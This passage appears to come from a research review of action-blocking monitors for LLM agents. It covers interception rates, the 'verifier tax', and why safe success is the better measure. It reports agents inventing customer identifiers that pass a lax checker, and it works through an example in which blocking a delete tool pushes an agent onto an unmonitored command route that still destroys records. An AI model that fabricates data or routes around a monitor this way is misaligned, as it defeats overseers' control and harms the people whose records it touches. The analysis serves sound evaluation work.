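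In the most cited finding, the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The 94% comes only from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The table compares the basic version with the safety version.

| Model and tasks | Success, basic | Safe success, basic | Success, checked | Safe success, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
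| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the checker, so blocking did not cause the low figures, but it did not raise them much either. Sah and colleagues call the extra conversation and computation the "verifier tax", and the checked versions used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues use the same term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

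Much of that gap came from invented identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the run counted as a success. The checker would probably have allowed the search as well, because its instructions were to approve every tool that looks up a customer. The rule doesn't cover invented identifiers, so more blocking under the same rule wouldn't fix the problem. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result.

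The 94% figure probably leaves out these invented identifiers. About 72 of the 345 checked retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B achieved the goal while breaking a rule, so at least 72 forbidden actions got through. If those were only 6% of all forbidden proposals, the checker would have blocked more than 1,100 others, or over three per run. But the study recorded only about 1.2 separate episodes of rejection per run across all checked runs.

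### Why blocked actions are a poor measure

Even an accurate interception rate is a poor measure of safety, because it counts proposals instead of runs. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden deletion four times, and the program blocks it three times and then lets it through, as the one in this study did. The interception rate is 75%, but the records are gone. The rate would be even higher if the agent repeated the proposal more times before the program let it through. The rate also doesn't show whether the agent can still do its work, since a monitor that blocks every action intercepts 100% of the forbidden ones but prevents the agent from completing any tasks.

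Safe success avoids these problems, but a rate of 50% doesn't show whether the other runs ended harmlessly or destroyed records. Sah and colleagues also report unsafe success, the share of runs that achieve the goal while breaking a rule. This measure excludes a run in which the agent deletes the records without a backup and then fails to send the report. The employer should therefore also count all runs with a violation, whether or not they achieved the goal.

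### How a block changes the rest of the run

When a monitor blocks an action, the agent samples another one, so monitoring changes the distribution of runs. Suppose that after logging in, the agent makes a backup with probability 30%, calls the delete tool with probability 60%, and sends a DELETE through *run command* with probability 10%. The monitor checks only the delete tool, and after each block the agent samples again with the same probabilities.

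| First action that the monitor allows | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| back up | 30% | 75% |
| delete tool | 60% | 0% |
| DELETE through *run command* | 10% | 25% |

The monitor blocks 86% of all forbidden proposals, but 25% of runs still break the rule, down from 70%. The route that the monitor can't detect becomes two and a half times as common.

In practice the probabilities also change, because the agent reads the rejection message. If the message made it choose *run command* 80% of the time, 58% of runs would break the rule, which is still below 70%. Correct blocks can't increase the share of runs that break that rule, because they happen only in runs that were about to break it and leave other runs unchanged. The agent might still replace one violation with a worse one. False alarms can increase the share, because a monitor that wrongly blocks a backup interrupts a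 safe run, and the agent may then turn to *run command*.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents might cope badly with blocks because a model has probably seen few training examples of runs that contain a refusal. If the model makes more mistakes in such unfamiliar situations, each mistake can lead to another. They present this as a hypothesis that no study in their survey has tested.

The data from Sah and colleagues give it little support. Their paper reports low recovery, with success in about 21% of GPT-OSS-20B's airline runs in which the checker or a tool had rejected something, but agents in this study rarely succeeded even without rejections. Across all the runs with a checker, agents succeeded in 21.3% of those with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both. The last rate may be lower partly because those tasks were harder.

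Whatever the size of the effect, a violation probability measured without the monitor doesn't apply once the monitor is running, and neither does a Markov chain learned from unmonitored runs, such as ProbGuard's. The employer has to test the agent and the monitor together.

### Whether other studies find the same

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier-tax figures in a search up to 30 August 2026, and they give the finding their lowest grade of certainty. They mention a benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule. That study had no monitor blocking actions, so it confirms that safe completion is difficult but doesn't show how blocking affects it.

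Studies that did block actions had mixed results. Agent-C raised safe success on the same benchmark. On other benchmarks, Soteria, which also gives a blocked agent a verified plan to return to, had higher safe success than its alternatives. Results were worse when the checker was a language model. When Kamath and colleagues used a model called DynaGuard to check Qwen3-32B's actions in retail tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 38% to 77%, but safe success fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. In the airline tasks, safe success hardly changed.

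Reddy and colleagues provide the best evidence that even a weak agent can recover after a gate blocks it. Their four gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. With new random seeds and three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In a smaller test, which nobody has repeated, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates added little in retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes.

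These figures measure whether the database ended in the correct state, so they may include runs that broke a rule along the way. Still, they make it unlikely that blocking generally prevents agents from finishing their tasks. The gates checked a few precise conditions against the database, whereas the checker in the verifier-tax study was a small language model instructed to approve the kinds of searches in which agents invented identifiers.
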